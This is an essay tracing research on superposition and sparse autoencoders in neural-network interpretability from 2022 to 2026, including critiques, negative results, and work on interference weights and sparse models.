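Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get the list. Researchers could train models without superposition, find the feature directions of an ordinary model after training, or train models with less superposition so that the directions are easier to find. They believed all three would work on toy models but would be very difficult for large language models.

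An L1 penalty is enough to remove superposition from a toy model. It adds the sum of the absolute activations, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. Each feature then has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and the network drops those that don't. This raises the loss, and the increase could be large for a language model, because such models represent people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and features that rare gain most from sharing neurons. Training toy models to resist adversarial changes to their inputs also reduced superposition, but eliminating it took changes 80 per cent as large as the input.

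This reasoning assumes that neurons are the scarce resource, but the real limit is usually the amount of arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only some of them on each input, so neurons for German text need not run on French text. With eight blocks and one running at a time, the model has eight times as many neurons for about the same arithmetic. In the ideal case, a model would do arithmetic only for active neurons. A neuron that responds to cats on 1 per cent of inputs and to cars on another 1 per cent would then need as much arithmetic as two dedicated neurons, so sharing would save nothing. Elhage and colleagues thought this ideal was probably too optimistic, but they expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition than ordinary ones.

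Finding the directions after training does not harm the model, because nothing in it changes. The hard part is the search, which is the sparse coding problem from the work on word vectors at a far larger scale. For a large language model, the data would be a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer. Nobody would know in advance how many features to look for. The search would also have to handle however much overlap between features training had produced, because nothing would have pushed the model to reduce it.

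The case for combining the two approaches is that reducing superposition slightly should barely increase the loss. If training has settled on the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, the loss curve is flat at that point, and near it the loss rises with the square of the distance. If halving the overlap raised the loss by 1 unit, a 5 per cent reduction would raise it by only about 0.01. Most of the decoding would still be left to do.

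### Trying to build readable neurons

Two months later, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger tested how far training alone could make neurons monosemantic. They used 512 features, each present in one input in 64, so that about eight were active at a time. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons had to recover them. The features therefore overlapped in the input, but the hidden layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own. They divided each neuron's strongest response to any feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

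Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but their neurons were very different. At the fastest rate, 503 of the features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were close to monosemantic. At slow rates, many neurons responded to a large share of all the features. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so the researchers tried starting every bias at about −1. A neuron with such a bias never fires and therefore cannot learn, so they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until the neurons switched on. This gave roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature at every learning rate.

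The method worked best when there were more neurons than features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks with cleaner neurons had a slightly higher loss, and with more than 512 they had a lower one. Jermyn and his colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemantic neurons compensate for having too few neurons. Extra neurons require more computation. When the researchers tried to reduce it by deleting connections at random, the loss rose so much that smaller, fully connected networks did better with the same amount of computation. Monosemantic neurons nearly vanished once the average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. Even the cleanest networks had about 65 neurons that responded to most features and together computed a rough linear correction to the output.

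Jermyn and Schiefer were also on the Anthropic team that abandoned this approach the following year. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that the team had pushed sparsity to its limit by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained the result with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. Only one feature is present at a time, and all four are equally common. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word.

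| The neuron fires on | What the model predicts | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A's word with certainty when on, an even split over three words when off | ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | An even split over two words, whether on or off | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy favours the polysemantic neuron because it heavily penalises predictions spread thinly over many words. Under squared error, added in the last column, the two strategies tie, which fits the finding that toy networks trained on squared error can reach the same loss with either kind of neuron. Bricken and colleagues had expected models without superposition to be possible but expensive, and useful for research even if nobody deployed them. They now considered the approach "fundamentally non-viable" for language models.

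This complicated the original diagnosis, because the one-neuron example shows that a neuron can be polysemantic even when features aren't packed into overlapping directions. Removing superposition would therefore not have made every neuron readable. The example resembles the solution Tom McGrath had found in the two-feature toy model, where the network blends both features into one.

### Recovering known features with a sparse autoencoder

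Work on decoding ordinary models had gone better. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published preliminary results in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether the simplest form of sparse coding would find features they had hidden.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector y and computes

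c = ReLU(Ey + b), ŷ = Dc

where E is a table of weights, b a list of biases, and D the dictionary, whose columns are directions of length 1. The list c says how strongly each dictionary direction is present, and it is longer than y. Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise the sparse coding objective of Olshausen and Field, with α as the weight of the sparsity penalty. The difference is that a single layer of weights computes the coefficients, where K-SVD has to search for them separately for each data point.

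Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input, since c has more entries than y. The penalty discourages this because copying requires coefficients with a larger sum. Suppose that y has 256 numbers and contains five features, each at strength 0.5, in random directions. The coefficients of the true description add up to 2.5. Copying the 256 numbers one by one takes coefficients that add up to about 14, because the vector is spread over all the coordinates.

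The Conjecture team built test data from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, combining about five of them for each data point. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. The team scored the learned dictionary by finding each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averaging over all the true features. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature.

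The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This surprised the team, who had thought the autoencoder might learn directions that reproduced the data well but were not the right ones. This did happen when the penalty was too weak, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features are right. Recovery also remained good when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true number of features, which is encouraging for real networks, where that number is unknown. Others, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, soon replicated the result. The method is biased, however, because the penalty shrinks every coefficient. For example, an autoencoder that has to reproduce the number 2 with a penalty equal to its output does best by outputting 1.5.

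Results on a small language model were much weaker. The team didn't know the model's true features, so they had to judge the dictionary by signs that had worked on the artificial data. One sign was that some entries never became active once the dictionary had more entries than there were features. In the language model, even the largest dictionary had no dead entries, which suggested more than 100,000 features in a model whose vectors had 256 numbers. But dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different directions, which hadn't happened with the artificial data when the dictionaries were large enough. Sharkey later regretted publishing the estimate because readers had made too much of it, and he suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

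If the figure was roughly right, decoding a large model might cost more than training it. Conjecture therefore found models without superposition "increasingly attractive" at the end of 2022. Ten months later, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion.

### Autoencoders on language models

Sharkey also supervised one of the two projects that made the method work on language models in 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint that September. They scored the features for interpretability with the automated method OpenAI had used to label GPT-2's neurons. On average, the features scored higher than neurons and than directions found by other decomposition methods. Changing a feature also had predictable effects on the model's output in the cases they studied. They concluded that it was "possible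 to resolve superposition in language models using a scalable, unsupervised method".

Anthropic published its own results three weeks later. Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model that they could not already explain, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They preferred autoencoders to older algorithms partly because autoencoders could handle that much data. They also worried that a more sophisticated algorithm would be "too strong", meaning that it might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

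Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Looking at neurons would not have revealed it. Only one neuron in the model had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

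Deleting the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing features to high values made the model write text that matched their labels. The autoencoder is trained without information about how the model uses the activations, so these effects are an independent check on the labels. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a nearly identical Arabic feature (correlation 0.91).

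These examples came from features that were easy to check, so the team also sampled features and neurons at random. A person who didn't know which were which rated the features much more interpretable. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and guessed whether a given token was among those that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance was 50. As with neurons, though, the labels fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

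In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. They could interpret little of what it found, apart from features for single tokens. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models.

Bricken and colleagues chose the size of their dictionary, so its readable features do not show that the layer held more features than neurons. The same is true of the BERT dictionary.

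### "Primarily an engineering problem"

Chris Olah had worked on every stage of this research since the Circuits project. An introductory article on AISafety.info quotes him as saying after these results that he was now very optimistic about superposition and considered it "primarily an engineering problem — hard, but less fundamental risk". Anthropic said much the same when it released the paper. Other researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical about how useful sparse autoencoders would be, according to the AISafety.info article.

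There was good evidence for part of this optimism. A year earlier, nobody had known whether any practical method could extract readable features from an MLP layer. Two groups had now done so with much the same method on different models, and the features affected the output in ways that matched their labels. The team had also found that more data made features sharper. A larger dictionary accounted for more of the layer, as one would hope if the remaining problems were ones of scale. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent, though it also had a weaker penalty.

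But the standard of success had changed. In 2022 the aim was to enumerate all the features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues said their most important claim was that the method finds features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", a much easier standard to meet. They said the question they were least able to answer was how fully the features explained the layer. They had no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and relied on several rough ones, including their own inspection. The most direct check would be to have a language model predict every feature's activity from its description and see how well the small model ran on the predictions. They estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens.

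Bricken and colleagues also found that the features changed with the size of the dictionary. With 512 entries, one feature responded to base64-encoded data. With 4,096 entries there were three, one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of true features, which smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely. If so, finding the correct number of features was less important than it had seemed.

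That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a model at a chosen level of detail. It fits less well with the safety argument of 2022, which needs a list of features that someone can know to be complete. If features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, a researcher can't tell from the dictionary when to stop, and more computing power doesn't obviously help. The engineering could go ahead without anyone knowing whether a network has a final list of features. In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and published the results as *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

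## Objections to treating superposition as the central obstacle, 2022 to 2026

Introductions to the field still present superposition as the main obstacle to understanding neural networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls polysemanticity "a primary bottleneck" and describes a consensus that researchers must analyze networks in a basis of sparse features rather than neurons. The safety case for this view comes from Elhage and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that claims about everything a model might do require a complete list of its features, which superposition hides. Critics have since disputed nearly every step of that argument, questioning whether the problem is new, whether a complete list exists and whether anyone needs one.

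### An old problem under a new name

Long before 2020, machine learning researchers were trying to train networks in which each neuron corresponds to one concept, a goal they called disentanglement. They called a layer that mixes concepts entangled. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works on the inner parts of networks, described entanglement as polysemanticity generalised from single neurons to whole layers.

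Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, turned this observation into a criticism in a 2023 forum post, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described entangled representations in 2012, and a large literature followed, so "entanglement" was the usual term when Olah and his colleagues wrote about neurons with several triggers in 2017 and 2020. Yet they hardly engaged with that literature. Casper concluded that much of the later work on polysemanticity and superposition was "not very novel". One of his examples was the SoLU function, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. This competition, known as lateral inhibition, was an established way to disentangle a layer, and AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012. But Casper credited the 2022 paper on toy models with a much more thorough discussion of earlier work.

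Elhage and colleagues argued that disentanglement and superposition are different problems. Work on disentanglement mostly concerns generative models, whose internal vectors have no privileged basis, and tries to create one by aligning the axes with a few major factors such as lighting or rotation. A layer of neurons already has a privileged basis, and many of its neurons are interpretable, so the question is why the others are not. A method that only chooses better axes also cannot give each feature its own axis when a layer has more features than neurons. This limit applies to one of the supervised methods in the survey by Räuker and colleagues, which decorrelates a layer's activations and then learns a rotation that aligns the axes with concepts chosen in advance.

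Some of the older results do apply to superposition. Räuker and colleagues cite a proof that disentanglement without labels is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two factors follow bell curves of equal width, the data points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so nothing in the data shows which axes are the factors. If the factors are sparse, most points lie along the factors' own directions, which makes those directions visible in the data. Sparse coding therefore depends on the kind of assumption the proof requires. Many generative models are built on the assumption that their inner vectors follow bell curves. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this may push the models into superposition, because a sum of many sparse features approaches a bell curve.

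One objection to Casper's post was that renaming and reframing a problem can be productive. Casper agreed that it sometimes is, but thought that in this case it had confused a generation of researchers and cut them off from useful methods. The vocabularies have since begun to merge. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats sparse autoencoders as a tool for "disentanglement", which it defines as turning polysemantic signals into monosemantic ones.

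Casper was right about the missing citations, and researchers probably wasted some effort by not reading older work. But an old problem can still be the central one, and the older methods mostly did not address the case with more features than dimensions.

### No single list of features

A list of features can be complete only if the network has a definite set of them. Bricken and colleagues had found that features split as their dictionary grew, and conjectured that a large enough dictionary would return the true set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken into smaller ones.

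They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and changed only the dictionary size. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. Replacing the activations with zeros would score 0.

| Dictionary entries | Average squared error | Performance kept |
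|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

As a dictionary grows, the error keeps falling, but ever more slowly, and no size stands out as the right one. To find out what the extra entries contribute, Leask and colleagues moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they called stitching. If a feature has strength 1 and the small dictionary already reproduces it, adding a second copy gives a strength of 2, and the error rises. If the small dictionary lacks the feature, adding it lowers the error. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity between entries' directions as a guide. Entries whose cosine similarity with every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error.

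Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this entry is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had missed the phrase altogether, and reading its entries would not have revealed the gap.

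Larger dictionaries had a different defect, in that their directions could be broken into more basic parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic parts. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To check such decompositions, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a direction's parts and asked it to pick the matching direction out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

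This is weaker evidence than the stitching. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest might be what is specific to Einstein. A sparse method will also return parts for any collection of vectors. But the parts closely resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with those entries did little harm, so they were not simply artifacts of the second autoencoder.

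Leask and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty can lead a dictionary to learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own perpendicular direction. With six dictionary entries, a blue square needs a coefficient of 1 for blue and 1 for square, which add up to 2. With nine unit-length entries, one for each coloured shape, a single coefficient of 1.41 reproduces the same point. The penalty is lower with nine entries, although the layer has only six features, so counting entries would overstate the number of features. The larger dictionary would also look like evidence of superposition in a layer that has none, because the entries for a blue square and a blue circle have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the six underlying features don't overlap.

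The same arithmetic produces a failure called feature absorption when one feature implies another. Since every dog is an animal, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by using its "dog" entry to represent the animal signal too and leaving its "animal" entry inactive on dogs. Someone who used the "animal" entry to detect animals would then miss every dog. Shi and colleagues count absorption and splitting among the documented failures of these methods, along with instability between random seeds, a familiar weakness of sparse coding.

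The most reasonable reply is to give up on a canonical list of features but keep using the dictionaries. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and say they do not know whether canonical units exist at all. They studied two fairly small models and none of the largest dictionaries. Their advice is sound for someone who wants to understand how a model handles chemistry or sarcasm, but it is much less help in certifying that no dangerous feature has been missed, because the 657 missing entries were noticed only after a larger dictionary had found them.

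### High scores from nearly random directions

Räuker and colleagues complained in 2022 that interpretability researchers often mistook hypotheses for conclusions, and asked them to compare their methods with random baselines and simpler techniques. When researchers did this for sparse autoencoders, the results were mostly discouraging.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They tested each detector on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training data, to see whether it had learned the right thing.

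The team compared two detectors. One was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a learned weighted sum of an activation vector's coordinates. The other could use only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The team expected the second to do better on new jailbreaks, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, and the detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse. The team concluded that linear probes need little compute and work very well, and gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

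In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on classification under difficult conditions that ought to favour them: little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test examples unlike the training ones. Probes on the autoencoders' features did not consistently beat the baselines in any of these conditions. The autoencoders at first seemed useful for finding accidental correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods then gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they had worked hard on a strong baseline. They also warned that lower reconstruction error, the measure on which newer autoencoders had been improving, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

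These results are better evidence about sparse autoencoders than about superposition. A probe for harmful intent is trained on labelled examples of it, whereas a dictionary has to find the concept without labels, so the comparison favours the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that dictionaries are useful for other tasks. The obvious candidate is finding concepts that nobody thought to label, which a supervised probe cannot do.

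*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, raised a more basic doubt by restricting how much an autoencoder could learn. As Shi and colleagues describe the experiment, the dictionary's directions start at random values and training is allowed to move them only slightly. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, such as how well a written description of a dictionary entry predicts when it is active.

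Among 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to any given feature typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it. Directions that stay near their random starting points are therefore unlikely to have found the model's features, so their good scores must largely come from something else. Part of the explanation may be the encoder, the weights that decide when an entry is active, which could learn to respond to a coherent set of inputs even if the entry's direction is nearly arbitrary. The evaluations may also be too easy, as earlier experiments on random directions in image networks and BERT suggested.

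The result means that a high average score is poor evidence that a dictionary has recovered the features a model uses, and much of the early optimism rested on such scores. It does not rule out that dictionaries learn some real features. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found affected the model's predictions for Arabic, and a second model had nearly the same one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a framework for exposing polysemanticity and redundancy hidden in the dictionaries themselves.

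### False weights between true features

Some of the researchers who had argued for listing features came to think that even a perfect list would leave much of the problem unsolved. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) pointed out that the weights between two layers are also in superposition. If both layers store overlapping features, one small table of weights has to encode every connection between those features. A researcher who knows the features exactly can calculate the weight from each feature in one layer to each feature in the next, but many of the results are what Olah and colleagues call interference weights, which are by-products of the overlap.

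The triangle of snouts, wheels and leaves is the simplest case. Suppose a network only has to copy these three features through two dimensions. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. Multiplying the weights into the two dimensions by the weights out of them gives the three 1s, but also −0.5 for each of the six other connections. Each −0.5 is the dot product of two feature directions, so reading the weights literally would wrongly suggest that the network has learned to treat a snout as evidence against a wheel.

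False connections can greatly outnumber real ones. In one of the toy networks that Olah and colleagues trained, 100 features share 20 dimensions and each feature appears on 2 per cent of inputs. Every feature has one real outgoing weight and 99 false ones, which would typically be about 0.22 in size if the directions were random. The real weights in this network are much larger, so one could tell them apart by size. In a second network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a less regular pattern of real connections, real and false weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues saw the same overlap in the one-layer language model of 2023, in the weights from its base64 feature to the tokens it predicts, so discarding small weights would discard real ones too.

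Olah and colleagues considered two principled ways to tell real weights from interference weights. One is to find which weights the network would learn if it had room for every feature, since further training in that larger space should remove most interference weights. The other is to delete each weight in turn and see whether the loss rises. Both require checking every pair of features. Anthropic was by then extracting tens of millions of features from its models, and 10 million features make 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues feared that they might eventually need billions of features. They therefore tried substitutes that needed less computation, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect. In the toy networks, these did better when judged by how much of the useful effect they captured than by how many real weights they found.

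A weight's size can mislead in other ways too. In a network trained on two groups of features that never appear together, the weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. These weights look like strong inhibition but do no harm, because the ReLU removes the false signal and the other group is absent anyway. A shared weight is also not always a sum of separate ones. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both. This makes it harder to recover the real weights with compressed sensing, which assumes that shared weights are sums of the real ones.

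In an informal note, Olah and colleagues suggested that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" to global circuit analysis, which seeks an account of a model's circuits that holds for all inputs. They asked readers to treat the note's claims with low confidence. Anthropic designed its attribution graphs, which trace why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, largely to avoid interference weights. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so most of these false weights are multiplied by zero.

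Their point corrects the 2022 programme more than it rejects it, since interference weights exist only because of superposition. But it undermines the hope that listing the features would by itself be a "solution to superposition". Much now depends on whether safety researchers can ignore these weights. Olah and colleagues think they probably can, because the weights are noise that doesn't improve the model's performance, but they are not fully convinced. The same noise may be one cause of adversarial examples, and a claim that a model never deceives anyone, on any input, would have to cover inputs designed to exploit that noise.

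### Managing without a list

Researchers who don't need a guarantee for all inputs may not need the features. Detecting harmful requests, for instance, takes only one direction. If a hundred other features are active at full strength in a layer of 768 dimensions, the typical false signal is 0.36, as calculated in the first section. A probe that detects a feature of strength 1 by firing above 0.5 would then raise a false alarm on about 8 per cent of inputs. Training can reduce the interference by turning the probe away from the features that interfere most often. Superposition therefore makes such a probe noisier but doesn't prevent researchers from building it, which is consistent with the near-perfect probes at Google DeepMind.

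Other tools also work without the list. Researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations, as in the early experiments with a "smile vector", or by changing the output of selected attention heads. Räuker and colleagues describe work that located where a transformer stores a particular fact and then edited it. They thought interpretability should be judged by what it lets engineers do, and proposed planting flaws in a model to see which methods help people find them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in a similar direction after its negative results. Later in 2025 it described its approach as "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem, measure progress on it, and use whatever method works.

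*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long forum post, also criticizes the argument from complete lists, sometimes called enumerative safety, and expresses more confidence in this criticism than in any of its others.

Räuker and colleagues also give the best reason for wanting more than probes, which is that a test set shows only the failures its designers thought of, whereas looking inside a model lets people search for flaws more openly. Probes have the same limit as test sets, because someone must first name the property and collect examples of it. A collection of probes can therefore be excellent at catching known dangers and still offer no assurance about unknown ones. A probe can also succeed at reading information that the model does not use, or fail to find information that is there.

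The more ambitious aim still has supporters. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they reach "an overwhelming level of power". But Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide for general readers, recounts that attempts to use dictionary features for work such as lie detection "generally failed to outperform simpler methods". According to the guide, researchers then gave up hope of a single master technique, and the field has since become exciting again, with a confusing number of methods in use.

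### The case against starting from neurons

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott objected to the whole strategy of explaining networks from neurons and circuits upwards. They argued that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour may not reduce to any set of mechanisms small enough for a person to grasp, so researchers should begin with high-level representations and work down only as far as they need to. If they are right, researchers could correctly label millions of features and still not understand the network.

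Casper's 2023 post made this worry more specific by dividing mechanistic research into two tasks, proposing an explanation of what part of a network does and testing it. He argued that testing had become easier, but that proposing an explanation resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification, which has never scaled well to large problems. Researchers had managed to propose explanations by choosing tasks so simple that they could have written the program themselves, and such tasks don't need deep learning. Mechanistic researchers had noticed the resemblance, since Olah compared networks with compiled programs in 2022, but Casper thought they had made little use of existing methods for extracting programs or decision trees from networks.

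By this account, the central obstacle is producing explanations. Removing superposition would give researchers cleaner variables, but they would still have to work out the program that uses them. The two problems are connected, though. Olah had put the variables first because the instructions are hard to interpret without them, and an automatic method would face the same difficulty. Casper conceded that the methods he recommended had not yet scaled to many practical problems either.

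Commenters replied that solving toy problems has often led to theories that work on real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but vague. He said that toy work should at some point produce competitive engineering, and that he had seen no clear trend towards this in six years of research on circuits. Christopher Potts of Stanford was more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He wrote that technical progress had been rapid and success stories were multiplying, even though people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

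Neither side has a decisive case. Critics can point to a decade of effort that has produced few tools in everyday use. But the claim that trained networks have no compact explanation is a conjecture, and partial explanations can be useful without being compact. The objection is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation of a model, which the 2022 safety argument required.

### Training the overlap away

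Researchers could also challenge the centrality of superposition by building models without it. Elhage and colleagues thought this was possible in principle because superposition appeared and disappeared at sharp boundaries in their toy networks, which suggested that every model might have a regime without it. Even if such a model performed badly, its features would be known, and researchers could use them as a reference for studying superposition in ordinary models.

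Anthropic's attempt to prevent polysemanticity by limiting activations failed in 2023, when models with only one active neuron at a time still had polysemantic neurons. A different approach limits the weights, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. A later neuron can read a feature through one weight if the feature has its own neuron, but it needs up to eight weights if the feature is spread over eight neurons, plus more to cancel interference from other features that share them. Sharing neurons therefore uses more of the limited weights.

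The early evidence on sparse weights was mixed. Räuker and colleagues report that researchers could sometimes remove almost 99 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of performance, which made the connections between neurons much simpler to follow. But one study found individual neurons in such networks no easier to interpret, and another found no evidence that making attention sparse helped. Pruning of this kind starts from a trained network, whose neurons may already share features.

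In November 2025, OpenAI reported on language models trained with most of their weights held at zero from the start. For simple tasks, its researchers could isolate small circuits whose parts they could understand, so training can apparently make a transformer's neurons easier to interpret. But these models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so they cannot replace commercial systems.

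That leaves sparse models with roughly the role that Elhage and colleagues had imagined for an uncompetitive model, as a research tool. A sparse model is useful for this only if it solves a task in the same way as the dense model people use, so that its readable circuit helps explain the dense model's unreadable one. If the dense model instead relies on methods that only overlapping features make possible, the sparse model will explain little beyond itself.
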